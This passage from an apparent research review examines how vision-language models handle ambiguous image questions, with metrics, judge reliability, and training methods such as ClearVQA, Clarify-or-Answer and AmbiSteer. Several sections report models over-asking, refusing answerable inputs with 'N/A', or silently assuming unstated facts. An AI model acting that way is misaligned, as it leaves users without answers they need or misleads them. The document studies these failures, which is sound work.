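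Participants were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake concerned something else. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then recommended one that they could install but that would arrive a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange made the topic feel settled. The replies also matched what participants had just asked for, which alone may have made them more acceptable.

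It would still be worth asking the man with three pill bottles which one he means, since the model might otherwise give him the wrong drug name. But after he answers "the one on the left", he may be less likely to question the dose if the model misreads it.

Warnings take less time than questions, but only because people can skip them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of systems that suggest decisions, assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that they did not always do so. Respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results.

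Specific warnings seem more useful than general ones. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about mistakes by AI agents analysing data. The most common mistake, at 56%, was an unchecked assumption about how the data was organised. In a small user study, people were more inclined to act on a warning if it came with a fix. This fits the earlier condition that a user should be able to change a stated assumption. "Did you mean the middle bottle?" gives the user something to change, while "AI can make mistakes" doesn't.

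### Whether disclosure changes what people rely on

Experiments on how users respond to expressed uncertainty have produced mixed results. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on a language model's answers whether or not it marked them as certain. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person expressions of doubt made people rely on answers less. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because a model that expresses some doubt seems honest.

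The content of the disclosure may matter more than its tone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. When a model chooses one interpretation without saying so, adding an explanation could therefore mislead users more. For example, a paragraph about what amoxicillin treats would make the answer more convincing without mentioning the other bottles.

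Developers also have a reason to leave doubts out of a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues examined the human ratings used to train language models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. This bias may teach models to omit caveats that would help users.

These experiments all concern uncertainty about whether an answer is true. No experiment appears to have tested whether disclosing an assumption changes what people do with a VLM's answer about an image. A direct test would give people the same ambiguous photos with an answer that rests on an unstated assumption, an answer that states its assumption, a conditional answer or a clarification question, then measure how long they took and whether they got the answer they needed. It should include blind participants and cases where the user doesn't know the missing fact. Stating "the middle bottle" probably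 helps someone who knows where their medicine is, but "I used the yearly average" may do little for someone who has never considered whether to use the average or the total.

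## How to measure the behaviour

Accuracy measures how often a model's replies match an answer key, but not whether the model had grounds for them. In the example with the three pill bottles, a lucky guess is scored as correct, while asking "Which bottle?" earns no credit.

A model can also become more accurate while getting worse at declining to answer, so choosing a model by accuracy alone can favour one that guesses more. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable text questions. DeepSeek R1 Distill had the highest average accuracy, at 81%, but declined to answer only 46% of the questions it should have declined. Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from, was 78% accurate and declined 66%.

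### Choosing ambiguous and clear inputs

A test of this behaviour needs inputs that are ambiguous, and the person who wrote a question is a poor judge of that. For *IRIS*, ten people each wrote 10 clear questions and 40 ambiguous ones about the same 50 photos, and at least one question meant to be ambiguous had only one reading. A safer method is to show each photo and question to several people who don't know the intended label, and let them answer "clear", "ambiguous" or "uncertain" so that researchers can set doubtful items aside.

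Each ambiguous input also needs a clear counterpart. Without clear inputs, a test can't penalise a model for always asking, which was the problem with RUMS. The best counterpart changes only what causes the ambiguity. For the pill bottles, that could be the same question with a photo of one bottle, or the same photo with the question "What is the medicine on the left?"

Keeping the question and changing the photo also prevents the wording from revealing the label, as it partly does in AQuA. Riedler and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether an input was ambiguous. It was right for 83.7% of a balanced set of AQuA questions, compared with 50% for guessing. If every question appears once with a photo that makes it ambiguous and once with a photo that makes it clear, a classifier given only the question can't do better than guessing.

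When the missing fact lies outside the photo, researchers can add it to the question instead. Cao and colleagues did this for questions such as whether a driver is allowed to be in the left lane, which depends on the country. They also made versions that add only irrelevant facts, so the model should still ask for clarification. These versions help identify models that stop asking whenever the prompt gets longer.

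### Coding the replies

The next step is to record what kind of reply the model gave. Suppose a parent photographs a bottle of children's medicine whose label gives a dose of 0.5 ml per kilogram, and asks, "How much should I give her?" Four yes-or-no questions separate the main kinds of reply:

| Code | Example | Gives a dose? | Shows that the weight is missing? | Shows how the dose varies? | Asks for the weight? |
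|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | "Give her 6 ml." | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming she weighs 12 kg, give her 6 ml." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional answer | "Give her 0.5 ml for each kilogram she weighs." | As a rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enumeration | "5 ml if she weighs 10 kg, 6 ml if 12 kg, 7.5 ml if 15 kg." | Several | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clarification question | "How much does she weigh?" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
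| Abstention | "I can't tell you the dose." | No | Sometimes | No | No |

"She weighs 12 kg, so give her 6 ml" also counts as a silent default.

Many replies fit more than one code. "Assuming she weighs 12 kg, give her 6 ml. What does she actually weigh?" states an assumption and asks a question. Coders can record the answers to all four questions instead of forcing the reply into one category. The model that judged replies for Riedler and colleagues applied a stricter rule and gave no credit for a question if the reply had already committed to one referent. Under that rule, "The middle bus is blue. Is that the one you meant?" doesn't count as asking for clarification, even though it lets the user correct the mistake.

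A reply like "The bus in the middle is blue" needs its own code, such as the "implicit" class that Testoni and colleagues used. They grouped clarifying questions and lists together as "explicit", so they had to reread those replies to find that all of them were lists. Using detailed codes from the start avoids this rereading, and researchers can still merge the codes later.

### A rubric that merges the codes

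Kirichenko and colleagues used a much broader category. A small language model judged whether each reply was an "abstention", using criteria they published in full. If a question leaves something out, a reply counts if it asks for clarification or covers several perspectives. If a question is ambiguous, a reply counts if it acknowledges this, even if it then answers every reading. "I don't know" also counts. A reply does not count if it gives a single answer "without any disclaimers".

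These criteria put abstention, clarification questions, enumeration and probably conditional answers in one category. That suits a study of how often models give definite answers they can't support. But a model that always said "I don't know" would get the same score as one that always asked for the missing fact.

The criteria are less clear about stated assumptions. One of the paper's examples is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" Suppose a model replies, "Assume she weighs 10 kg, so the answer is 50 mg." This is a single answer, which suggests a fail, and it lacks the "explicit expression of uncertainty" that the criteria call for. But "assume" might count as a disclaimer, and the reply identifies the missing fact, which the criteria encourage. Whether the reply passes could therefore depend on how strict the judge is.

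The judge also saw a label for whether the model should have abstained. The judge was told that the label might be wrong, but the label could still influence its decision in a borderline case like this one. The people who checked the judge's work could call a reply a "partial abstention", but the judge had to answer yes or no.

Researchers could run the judge twice, once with an added rule that accepts stated assumptions and once with a rule that rejects them. The difference between the two scores would show how many replies depend on the choice of rule.

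### Checking whether the question helped

A model can ask a sensible-sounding question that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For the driver in the left lane, one of the models trained by Cao and colleagues asked whether the road was one-way or two-way. The simulated user replied that it was two-way, and the model wrongly concluded, without finding out which country the road was in, that the driver wasn't allowed in that lane.

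A second turn can test whether the model's clarifying question helped. The researcher answers the question, lets the model reply again and checks the final answer. The test should also include the model's best answer with no reply from the user and its answer after an irrelevant reply. Otherwise, a high final score might only mean that the model would have guessed correctly anyway.

Cao and colleagues also measured whether the user's reply changed the model's answer. If it didn't, the clarifying question probably wasn't worth asking. But an answer can change from right to wrong, so they used this measure as a diagnostic and relied mainly on final answer accuracy.

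Both Cao and colleagues' study and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), which introduced the ClearVQA dataset, used a language model to play the user. In the ClearVQA tests, GPT-4 wrote the user's reply by comparing the model's question with a reference question. A good question that differed from the reference might therefore get an unhelpful reply. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o make up a plausible reply from the photo. If the reply named a different country from the one the answer key was based on, a model that reasoned correctly from the reply could still be marked wrong. It would be better to give the simulated user the missing fact in advance and tell it to reveal that fact only if the model's question calls for it.

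### Scoring 100 ambiguous and 100 clear inputs

With coded replies to both kinds of input, three measures describe most of the behaviour:

- **Clarification rate:** the share of ambiguous inputs on which the model asks a relevant clarification question. The enumeration rate is the equivalent for lists.
- **Over-asking rate:** the share of clear inputs on which the model asks or abstains.
- **Behavioural accuracy:** the share of all inputs that the model handles in the right way, by asking or listing when the input is ambiguous and answering directly when it is clear.

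Suppose three models each receive 100 ambiguous and 100 clear inputs, and either answer directly or ask:

| Model | Asks on ambiguous inputs | Asks on clear inputs | Handled correctly | Behavioural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 0 + 100 | 50% |
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 100 + 0 | 50% |
| Selective | 70 | 10 | 70 + 90 | 80% |

If the test used only ambiguous inputs, the model that always asks for clarification would score 100% and the selective model 70%, so the test would rank the worse model higher.

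When Riedler and colleagues combined an instruction with a change to the models' activations, the models asked for clarification or listed candidates on 86.4% of ambiguous inputs, but also on 66.3% of clear ones. Behavioural accuracy averaged only 59.0%, not far above the 50% a model would get by always asking.

Cao and colleagues' results show the same problem in final-answer accuracy. On ClearVQA, which includes clear questions, a small Qwen model that always asked for clarification got 20.5% right, while a version that chose when to ask got 34.5%. On a set of only ambiguous questions, the model that always asked scored slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 37.5%.

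#### When ambiguous inputs are rare

Behavioural accuracy also depends on how many of the inputs are ambiguous. In the older collections that Chen and colleagues labelled, 3.7% of questions were ambiguous about what they referred to. With that mix, the selective model's behavioural accuracy would be

0.037 × 70% + 0.963 × 90% ≈ 89%

A model that always answers would score 96%, because almost every question is clear. It could still be worse than a model that sometimes asks for clarification, since a wrong dose can do far more harm than a needless question.

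The earlier rule for asking or answering can take those costs into account. Suppose each ambiguous input has two equally likely readings, and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Asking is then worth 2 − c more than guessing, where c is what the question costs the user. Out of 1,000 inputs, the selective model asks about 26 ambiguous ones and 96 clear ones, so it does better than always answering if

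26 × (2 − c) > 96 × c

This holds when c is below about 0.43. If wrong answers are useless but harmless, the gain from asking falls to 0.5 − c, and the limit on c falls to about 0.11. Researchers should therefore report the clarification and over-asking rates separately, so that developers can weight them by their own mix of inputs and by how bad wrong answers and clarifying questions are in their application.

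The same goes for precision, the share of a model's clarifying questions that were needed, which ClearVQA reports along with recall. The selective model's precision is 70/80, or 87.5%, in the balanced test but about 21% with the realistic mix.

### High detection with many false rejections

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a real model that would score well on half of such a test. In *ProgressLM*, they asked 14 VLMs to estimate how much of a task a robot had completed. Each model received a demonstration of the whole task and one photo taken partway through, and had to give a percentage, or "N/A" if the photo didn't fit the demonstration. The researchers made unanswerable items by altering either the photo or the demonstration.

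InternVL3.5-38B was relatively good at recognising the unanswerable items, but it also replied "N/A" to 38.3% of the answerable ones, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5. When the demonstration was a series of images, the model rejected 51.3% of answerable photos taken from a different camera angle than the demonstration, but only 0.5% of those taken from the same angle. It seems to have treated an unfamiliar view as a mismatch.

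Prompting the model instead to find the closest step in the demonstration before estimating progress cut its false rejections to 3.7%, but the average error of its estimates rose from 33.4 to 51.3. The model may have previously rejected some items it would have got badly wrong, although the new prompt also changed how it made its estimates. An answerable photo can still be too hard for a particular model, so a false rejection isn't always a bad decision.

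### Coverage and risk

Researchers who study when a model should abstain usually judge the decision by the errors it prevents. They call this approach selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk et al., 2022) applied the approach to questions about images. The system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

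The most accurate of the four systems tested got 70% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When its own probabilities were used to decide which questions it should answer, it could answer only 6.8% of them while keeping its error rate on those answers to 1%. A separately trained component that predicted whether each answer was right raised that share to 15.7%. A perfect predictor would have raised it to 65.7%.

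These systems are much older than current VLMs, but the measures still apply. In the 200-input example, suppose every ambiguous input has two equally likely readings and the models make no other mistakes:

| Model | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 200 | 50 | 100% | 25% |
| Selective | 120 | 15 | 60% | 12.5% |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

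Coverage and risk are two separate numbers, which makes models hard to rank. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed a single score called Effective Reliability. A right answer scores up to 1 point, a wrong answer incurs a chosen penalty, and an abstention scores 0. The penalty makes answering worthwhile only above a certain level of confidence, as does the one Kalai and colleagues suggest.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers greatly affects the scores. At a penalty of 1, the paper's most accurate system scored 47.7% when it answered every question and 55.5% when it used a trained component to decide when to abstain. At a penalty of 10, the scores were −153.3% and 25.9%.

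A fixed penalty also avoids a problem with thresholds. Whitehead and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on one set of questions gave roughly the intended risk on similar questions, but *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that this doesn't hold for different kinds of questions. Risk estimates are also unreliable when the model answers very few questions, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting them below 50 answers. A model that makes no mistakes in 20 answers could still have a true error rate of almost 14%.

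Like Kalai and colleagues' scoring, Effective Reliability gives a useful question no more credit than "I don't know", which is a weakness when inputs are ambiguous. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the model that always answers in the 200-input example scores (150 − 50)/200, or 50%. The selective model scores (105 − 15)/200, or 45%, because its 70 useful questions get no credit and its 10 needless ones replace right answers.

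Coverage and risk also don't separate ambiguous inputs from hard ones. A model can lower its risk by declining to read tiny print, even if it still guesses which bottle the user means whenever an image shows several. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) describes a system that could help with hard inputs. When a VLM is unsure, a language model asks it further questions about the image and checks whether reliable evidence supports the VLM's first answer.

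### A test for hidden dependence

Coders may not notice that a reply depends on something the user never supplied, such as the choice between averages and totals behind the film-budget charts. Researchers can look for such cases by changing the missing fact and seeing whether the answer changes:

1. Ask the original question and save the reply.
2. Ask it again in separate sessions, supplying a different plausible value of the hidden variable each time.
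3. Compare the answers. If they differ by enough to matter to the user, the result depends on that variable.
4. Check whether the original reply showed this.

For the bottle of children's medicine, the researcher might supply weights of 10, 12 and 15 kg and get doses of 5, 6 and 7.5 ml. If the original reply was "Give her 6 ml", it didn't show that the dose depended on weight, and the match with the second dose suggests that the model assumed 12 kg. If the reply had stated that assumption, the user would have known that the dose depended on weight, but not by how much.

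The share of hidden cases is then

hidden-dependence rate = inputs where the answer changes and the reply didn't show it ÷ inputs where the answer changes

An input drops out of the calculation if the answer stays the same, as with the angle of the worksheet rectangle's diagonal.

Researchers should run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. As a control, they should also supply an irrelevant fact, such as the child's name, to see how much the answer changes when no relevant information has been added. The values have to be realistic, because assuming the Moon's gravity would change almost any answer about a falling ball.

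The test can also miss a variable that the correct answer depends on. If the model ignores the child's weight and says "6 ml" every time, its answers won't change even though the right dose does. For calculations like this one, researchers can check the model's answers against the correct formula. They also have to think of each variable to test. If they vary only the child's weight, they won't discover that the dose also depends on when the child last took the medicine.

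The driving-scene test by Javadov and colleagues was similar but used extra camera views instead of a missing fact. Cao and colleagues checked whether a reply changed the model's answer, which covers the second and third steps, but only for facts the model asked about. When a model silently assumes a default, it asks no question, so the researcher has to choose the fact.

### How far to trust the scores

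**People disagree about what counts as ambiguous.** At AQuA's two most ambiguous levels, the majority choice matched the label in only 64% of cases, so a model that always followed the majority would score about 64%. The Qwen model that Jang and Kim tuned scored 82% and 86% on those levels, which shows that it had learned AQuA's rules well, but not that it had better judgement than people. Researchers could give partial credit in proportion to how many people chose each response, or count only the questions on which people agreed.

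**Model judges make mistakes.** Most of these studies used a language model to code the replies and had people check a sample:

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Kim | Which of four strategies the reply used | 98.5% | 400 |
| Riedler and colleagues | Whether it asked for clarification | 90–91% | 100 |
| Riedler and colleagues | Whether it listed several referents | 89–90% | 100 |
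| Kirichenko and colleagues | Whether it was an abstention | 88% | About 150 |
| Cao and colleagues | Whether a question would resolve the ambiguity | 84% | 30% of the test set |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but it can badly distort the results for rare behaviour. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real clarification questions and wrongly finds one in 10% of other replies. If the model's true clarification rate is r, the judge will report

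0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

A model that never asks would appear to ask 10% of the time, and a model that asks 70% of the time would appear to ask 66% of the time. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes on short, direct answers, but researchers should check them on the kinds of replies the tested models give. Riedler and colleagues chose their sample for clarification questions from a setting where such questions were fairly common, so the agreement rate may not apply to models that rarely ask.

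Results also depend on whether the judge is given the image. Testoni and colleagues gave their judge only the text of the reply, and the people who checked the judge saw only the text too. A judge that was given the image agreed with people much less. The text may be enough to tell whether a reply lists several buses, but checking that those buses exist requires the image. Riedler and colleagues had a person compare some replies with the images. Among the 50 replies to ambiguous questions checked for each model, 9 to 16 correctly listed several referents but got facts about them wrong. A reply that lists three pill bottles but misreads all their labels could therefore get full marks for behaviour.

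**Deleting words from a question doesn't always make it ambiguous.** Deletion is an easy way to make test questions, but people may still be able to answer them from the photo or common knowledge. A relabelling of ClearVQA found that only about half of its supposedly ambiguous questions were ambiguous. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset because people could answer many of its questions without the missing context.

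Deletion can also make the gap too obvious. Kirichenko and colleagues cut some school mathematics problems down to the final question, such as "How many does he have left?", and OpenAI's o1 declined to answer about 95% of them. But when they removed the patient's details from multiple-choice medical questions, models almost never declined, perhaps because the list of answers encouraged them to choose one. We can't infer much from either result about how models respond to someone who photographs three bottles and thinks the question is clear. Questions from real users are harder to collect, but they contain the omissions that people actually make.

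**The rubric can change the result.** In the HumblePRM experiments, the same untrained model had an abstention rate of 48.66% under one rubric and 21.8% under another. Differences between studies may come from the scoring as much as from the models. If researchers publish the replies, the label each one received and the judge's full instructions, others can rescore the replies under a different rubric, such as one that gives credit for stating an assumption ("assume she weighs 12 kg").

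## Training and steering models to ask when it matters

A model that asks "Which bottle?" about a photo of three pill bottles should still answer directly when the photo shows only one. Instructing o3 and GPT-4o to ask every time produced relevant questions on RUMS, but the same instruction would also produce a needless question about the single bottle. A better method would change how the model responds to ambiguous inputs without affecting how it responds to clear ones. Three studies of VLMs have tried this. One trained the whole model to ask, another trained a separate controller to decide when to ask, and the third changed the model's activations as it generated its response.

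### ClearVQA: making ambiguous questions from clear ones

A model can learn to ask from examples, but it needs thousands of them, and the trainers have to know what each user meant. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* therefore builds its dataset, ClearVQA, from clear questions in existing datasets. GPT-4, given a caption instead of the image, made each question vaguer and wrote a clarification question that would recover the original meaning.

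| What GPT-4 changed | Clear question | Ambiguous version | Clarification question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | What are these umbrellas made of? | What are they made of? | Are you referring to the colourful umbrellas? |
| The purpose of the question | In what popular city can I find this type of bus? | Where can I find this type of bus? | Do you want to know which popular city has it? |
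| The spelling | Where can I find this type of bus? | Where can I find this type of bush? | By "bush", do you mean "bus"? |

The training helped most on misspelled questions. The larger of the two trained models improved by 9.3 points on them, compared with 4.5 points on questions with an unclear purpose. Yet a sensible reader would ignore some typos and answer, such as "bush" in a question about a photo that shows a bus and no bush.

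The dataset has 17,334 training questions and 4,025 test questions, which volunteers checked. The researchers used it to train two versions of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models first imitated examples of asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous and answering when it was clear. They then learned from pairs of better and worse replies through direct preference optimization (DPO). For an ambiguous question, the better reply was a clarification question and the worse one was a direct answer. For a clear question, the researchers had the model write a needless clarification question and marked it as worse than the right answer, so the training directly discouraged over-asking.

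The 13B model asked about 54.1% of the ambiguous test questions, and 93.9% of its questions were needed. Because the test had equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, its over-asking rate must have been

0.541 × (1 − 0.939) / 0.939 ≈ 3.5%

The same calculation for GPT-4o, which was told to ask if a question seemed ambiguous, gives asking rates of 44.5% on ambiguous questions and 18.5% on clear ones. DPO also seems to have helped. Before DPO, the 13B model asked about only 45.5% of the ambiguous questions, and its over-asking rate was nearly the same (3.8%).

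The trained models probably perform worse than these results suggest. GPT-4 had edited all the ambiguous questions and none of the clear ones, so a model could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, the 13B model asked for clarification only 41% of the time. That test had no clear questions, so it doesn't measure over-asking.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The volunteers judged about 96% of the questions with unclear referents to be ambiguous, but when Riedler and colleagues had one annotator relabel 1,928 of them, the annotator judged only 51.6% ambiguous and 32.8% clear. The rest were uncertain or of poor quality. The trained model may therefore have earned credit for asking some needless clarifying questions.

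Letting the 13B model ask before answering raised its score from 31.6% to 37.9%. To check whether any extra text would have helped as much, the researchers replaced the exchange with a caption of the image and a fixed "yes". The model then scored 33.3%, so most of the gain came from the exchange itself.

The simulated user could only reply "yes" or "no", which limits how much information each question can get. If the user is equally likely to mean any of three bottles, "Do you mean the one on the left?" has a one-in-three chance of a "yes", while an open question such as "Which one?" would identify the bottle in one reply. The model could ask up to three times, but most of the improvement came from the first question. After a "no", the models seldom asked a truly new question.

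### Clarify-or-Answer: deciding first, then asking once

ClearVQA's models jointly learn when to ask and what to ask. Cao and colleagues separated these tasks in a system called Clarify-or-Answer. A controller decides whether to ask, a second component writes the question, and a third gives the final answer. The system asks at most one question.

To train it, they built ContextClarify, which has 275 ambiguous items that each lack one fact from outside the image. Each item has a clear partner with the same photo and the missing fact in the question. For example, "Is this behavior legal?" becomes "Is this behavior legal in Germany?" The controller learned from labelled examples, and the test used 42 items of each kind. The over-asking rates below follow from the accuracy and recall that Cao and colleagues report:

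| Controller | Version | Asked on ambiguous items (%) | Asked on clear items (%) | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted | 38.1 | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained | 83.3 | 42.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Prompted | 42.9 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Trained | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | Prompted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | Trained | 23.8 | 16.7 | 53.6 |

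Training helped the 7B controller tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also more than doubled its over-asking rate. The two smaller controllers did little or no better than chance. The limit of one question stops the system from asking repeatedly, but the system can still ask one needless question, although Cao and colleagues write that the limit prevents over-asking. On ClearVQA, which it hadn't trained on, the 7B controller asked for clarification on about 80% of the ambiguous questions and 75% of the clear ones.

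#### The reward for a good question

The component that writes the question learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote two questions for each ambiguous item, and training made the higher-scoring one more likely. The score has five parts. Take the earlier example of the driver in the left lane, where the missing fact is the country. The table compares a useful question with one that only repeats the user's words, using made-up similarity scores:

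| What the reward checks | Possible points | "Which country are you driving in?" | The user's question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a question of under 50 words? | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does it ask for the right kind of fact? | 0.3, 0.1 or −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Would the reply change the final answer? | 0.5 or −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Does it differ from the user's question? | 0.3, −0.1 or −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
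| How similar is it to a human-approved question? | 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The check for whether a question is new is easy to pass. It divides the number of words the two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, and any result below 0.6 earns full points. "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?" and "Is it allowed to drive on the left lane?" share 7 of 12 words, or 0.58, so the second would count as new. The check still seems to help. When Cao and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time for InternVL3-2B in a later version of the paper, removing this check hurt performance the most.

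People rated a sample of the models' clarifying questions from 0 to 2 for how well a reply would resolve the ambiguity. The 7B model averaged 0.50 with prompting, 0.81 after imitating examples, and 0.94 after reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means "partially resolved", so even the best version's questions often left some ambiguity.

#### Gains in final answers

The complete system answered more questions correctly than the same models with a prompt that let them choose between asking and answering:

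| Model | Test | Prompted (%) | Clarify-or-Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ContextClarify | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ContextClarify | 23.6 | 31.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | ContextClarify | 10.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ClearVQA | 26.3 | 37.5 |

The average gain is 15.3 points, but better questions can't account for all of it. InternVL3-2B gained the most, 26.3 points, but its trained controller asked a question on only 17 of 84 test items. If the final answers come from the same mix of items, the user's replies could have corrected at most 20% of them. The rest of the gain must then have another cause, such as the different prompts the two versions received. The 3B model also gained 8 points with a controller that did no better than chance.

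### AmbiSteer: changing activations instead of weights

Riedler and colleagues didn't retrain the models at all. Their method, AmbiSteer, uses a steering vector, which is the average difference in a model's internal activations between two kinds of reply. They took many questions about images and paired two replies to each. One reply asked for clarification or listed several referents, and the other described a single referent. If h⁺ stands for the activations with the first reply and h⁻ for those with the second, the steering vector is

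v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the difference is (2, 0) for one pair of replies and (4, 2) for another, then v, their average, is (3, 1). As in Pramono and colleagues' experiments, the researchers change the activations from h to h + αv while the model writes its reply. Here, a positive α pushes the model towards asking or listing, and a negative α towards a direct answer. In the example, setting α to 0.5 would add (1.5, 0.5) to h.

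Two replies can also differ in length and wording, and v might capture those differences instead. In the main version, Riedler and colleagues therefore showed the model both replies as options A and B and compared its activations when it chose A with those when it chose B. This worked more consistently across models than comparing the full replies.

Pramono and colleagues found the direction they used in their physics videos by comparing answerable and unanswerable inputs. AmbiSteer derives its vector by comparing two replies to the same input, so the vector captures how to reply but not whether the question is ambiguous.

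#### Steering needs an instruction

Riedler and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used ClearVQA questions to study asking and AQuA questions to study listing. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, the models almost never asked by default, and steering alone kept the clarification rate below 20% for all three. These are the rates for Qwen3-VL:

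| Method | Clarification rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Steering alone | 3 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 44 |
| Both | 92 |

The combination gave the highest rate for every model on both datasets. In an earlier Qwen3-VL experiment, Pramono and colleagues similarly found that adding a signal to the activations had much more effect when the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

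But the combination also made the models ask or list on about two thirds of the clear inputs. Behavioural accuracy averaged 59.0% over the three models and both datasets, slightly worse than the 61.6% with the instruction alone. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ClearVQA fell from 63.0% to 51.3% even though its clarification rate doubled.

#### A classifier chooses the direction

AmbiSteer keeps the instruction and adds a classifier that predicts whether the input is ambiguous. The classifier is a linear probe on Qwen3-VL's activations at the end of the prompt. If it predicts ambiguity, AmbiSteer steers the model towards asking or listing. Otherwise, it steers the model towards a direct answer. AmbiSteer uses this classifier to steer all three models.

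| Method | Asked or listed on ambiguous inputs (%) | Asked or listed on clear inputs (%) | Behavioural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and steering | 86.4 | 66.3 | 59.0 |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6 | 17.0 | 77.0 |

Choosing the direction at random gave about 56%, so the improvement depends on the classifier's predictions. With the true labels instead of those predictions, accuracy would have been about 88%. Behavioural accuracy improved for every model on both datasets.

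One of the two kinds of accuracy the paper reports measures how well the steering direction separates clarifying questions, such as "Which man?", from direct answers, such as "He is holding a phone". The separation was almost perfect from the middle layers onwards, with 99.2% to 100% accuracy in the layers the researchers steered. Both replies in each pair went with the same photo and question, so this accuracy doesn't measure whether the direction can detect that a photo contains several men.

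Detecting ambiguity was harder. The classifier was right for 77.2% of ClearVQA inputs and 93.8% of AQuA inputs. A classifier given only the questions got 59.2% on ClearVQA and 83.7% on AQuA, which makes the higher AQuA score less impressive because the wording alone often indicated whether a question was ambiguous. A deployed model would receive questions from many users with different habits, so the ClearVQA result may be the better guide.

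#### Where AmbiSteer fails

The source of the errors differed between the datasets. On ClearVQA, when a model responded in the wrong way, the classifier had mislabelled the input in 72% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the model, so a better classifier would probably prevent many of these errors. On AQuA, the classifier had labelled the input correctly in 58% to 83% of such cases, but the model still failed to respond as intended. Steering also made some replies repeat themselves endlessly, at most 23 of 600 in any setting.

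Some of the lists were also wrong. In the human check of AQuA replies mentioned earlier, 9 to 16 of each model's 50 replies to ambiguous questions were lists with factual errors, and another 26 to 31 were accurate lists. At least a fifth of the lists therefore contained a mistake.

Riedler and colleagues didn't check unsteered replies in the same way, so the mistakes may reflect how well these models read images rather than the steering. Listing also gives a model more chances to be wrong, because it has to describe every candidate instead of one.

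### Useful and needless questions in ordinary use

All three studies tested roughly equal numbers of ambiguous and clear inputs. If the rates from the tests held for 1,000 questions of which only 3.7% were ambiguous, the share in Chen and colleagues' older collections, users would get these numbers of useful and needless questions or lists:

| Method | Test | Useful | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
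| ClearVQA's 13B model | ClearVQA | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction | ClearVQA | 16 | 178 |
| Clarify-or-Answer, 7B | ContextClarify | 31 | 413 |
| AmbiSteer | ClearVQA and AQuA | 27 | 164 |

The methods were tested on different questions, so the table can't be used to rank them, and no study appears to have compared all three on the same test. The table does show how much a low over-asking rate matters. ClearVQA's model detects fewer ambiguous questions than AmbiSteer, but it would be much less annoying to use because it asks for clarification less often when none is needed. Its training included needless clarifying questions as examples of what not to do, which may explain the lower over-asking rate.

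Which behaviors were rewarded also mattered when Jang and Kim trained small models on AQuA, in the HumblePRM experiments, and in De Min and colleagues' tests. In De Min and colleagues' tests, one model made suggestions almost endlessly when the reward for them was too high.

### Adding the cost of a question

None of the three VLM methods accounts for the consequences of a wrong answer. They are designed to detect ambiguity, so they would treat a question about the colour of a bus the same way as one about a child's dose of medicine. Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, a controller that accounts for the drawbacks of asking.

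*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a system that helps a simulated shopper identify an item such as a jacket. The system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. In the earlier rule for asking or answering, L = 1 and c = 0.1, so a question that would resolve the ambiguity is worth asking whenever the best guess has less than a 95% chance of being right.

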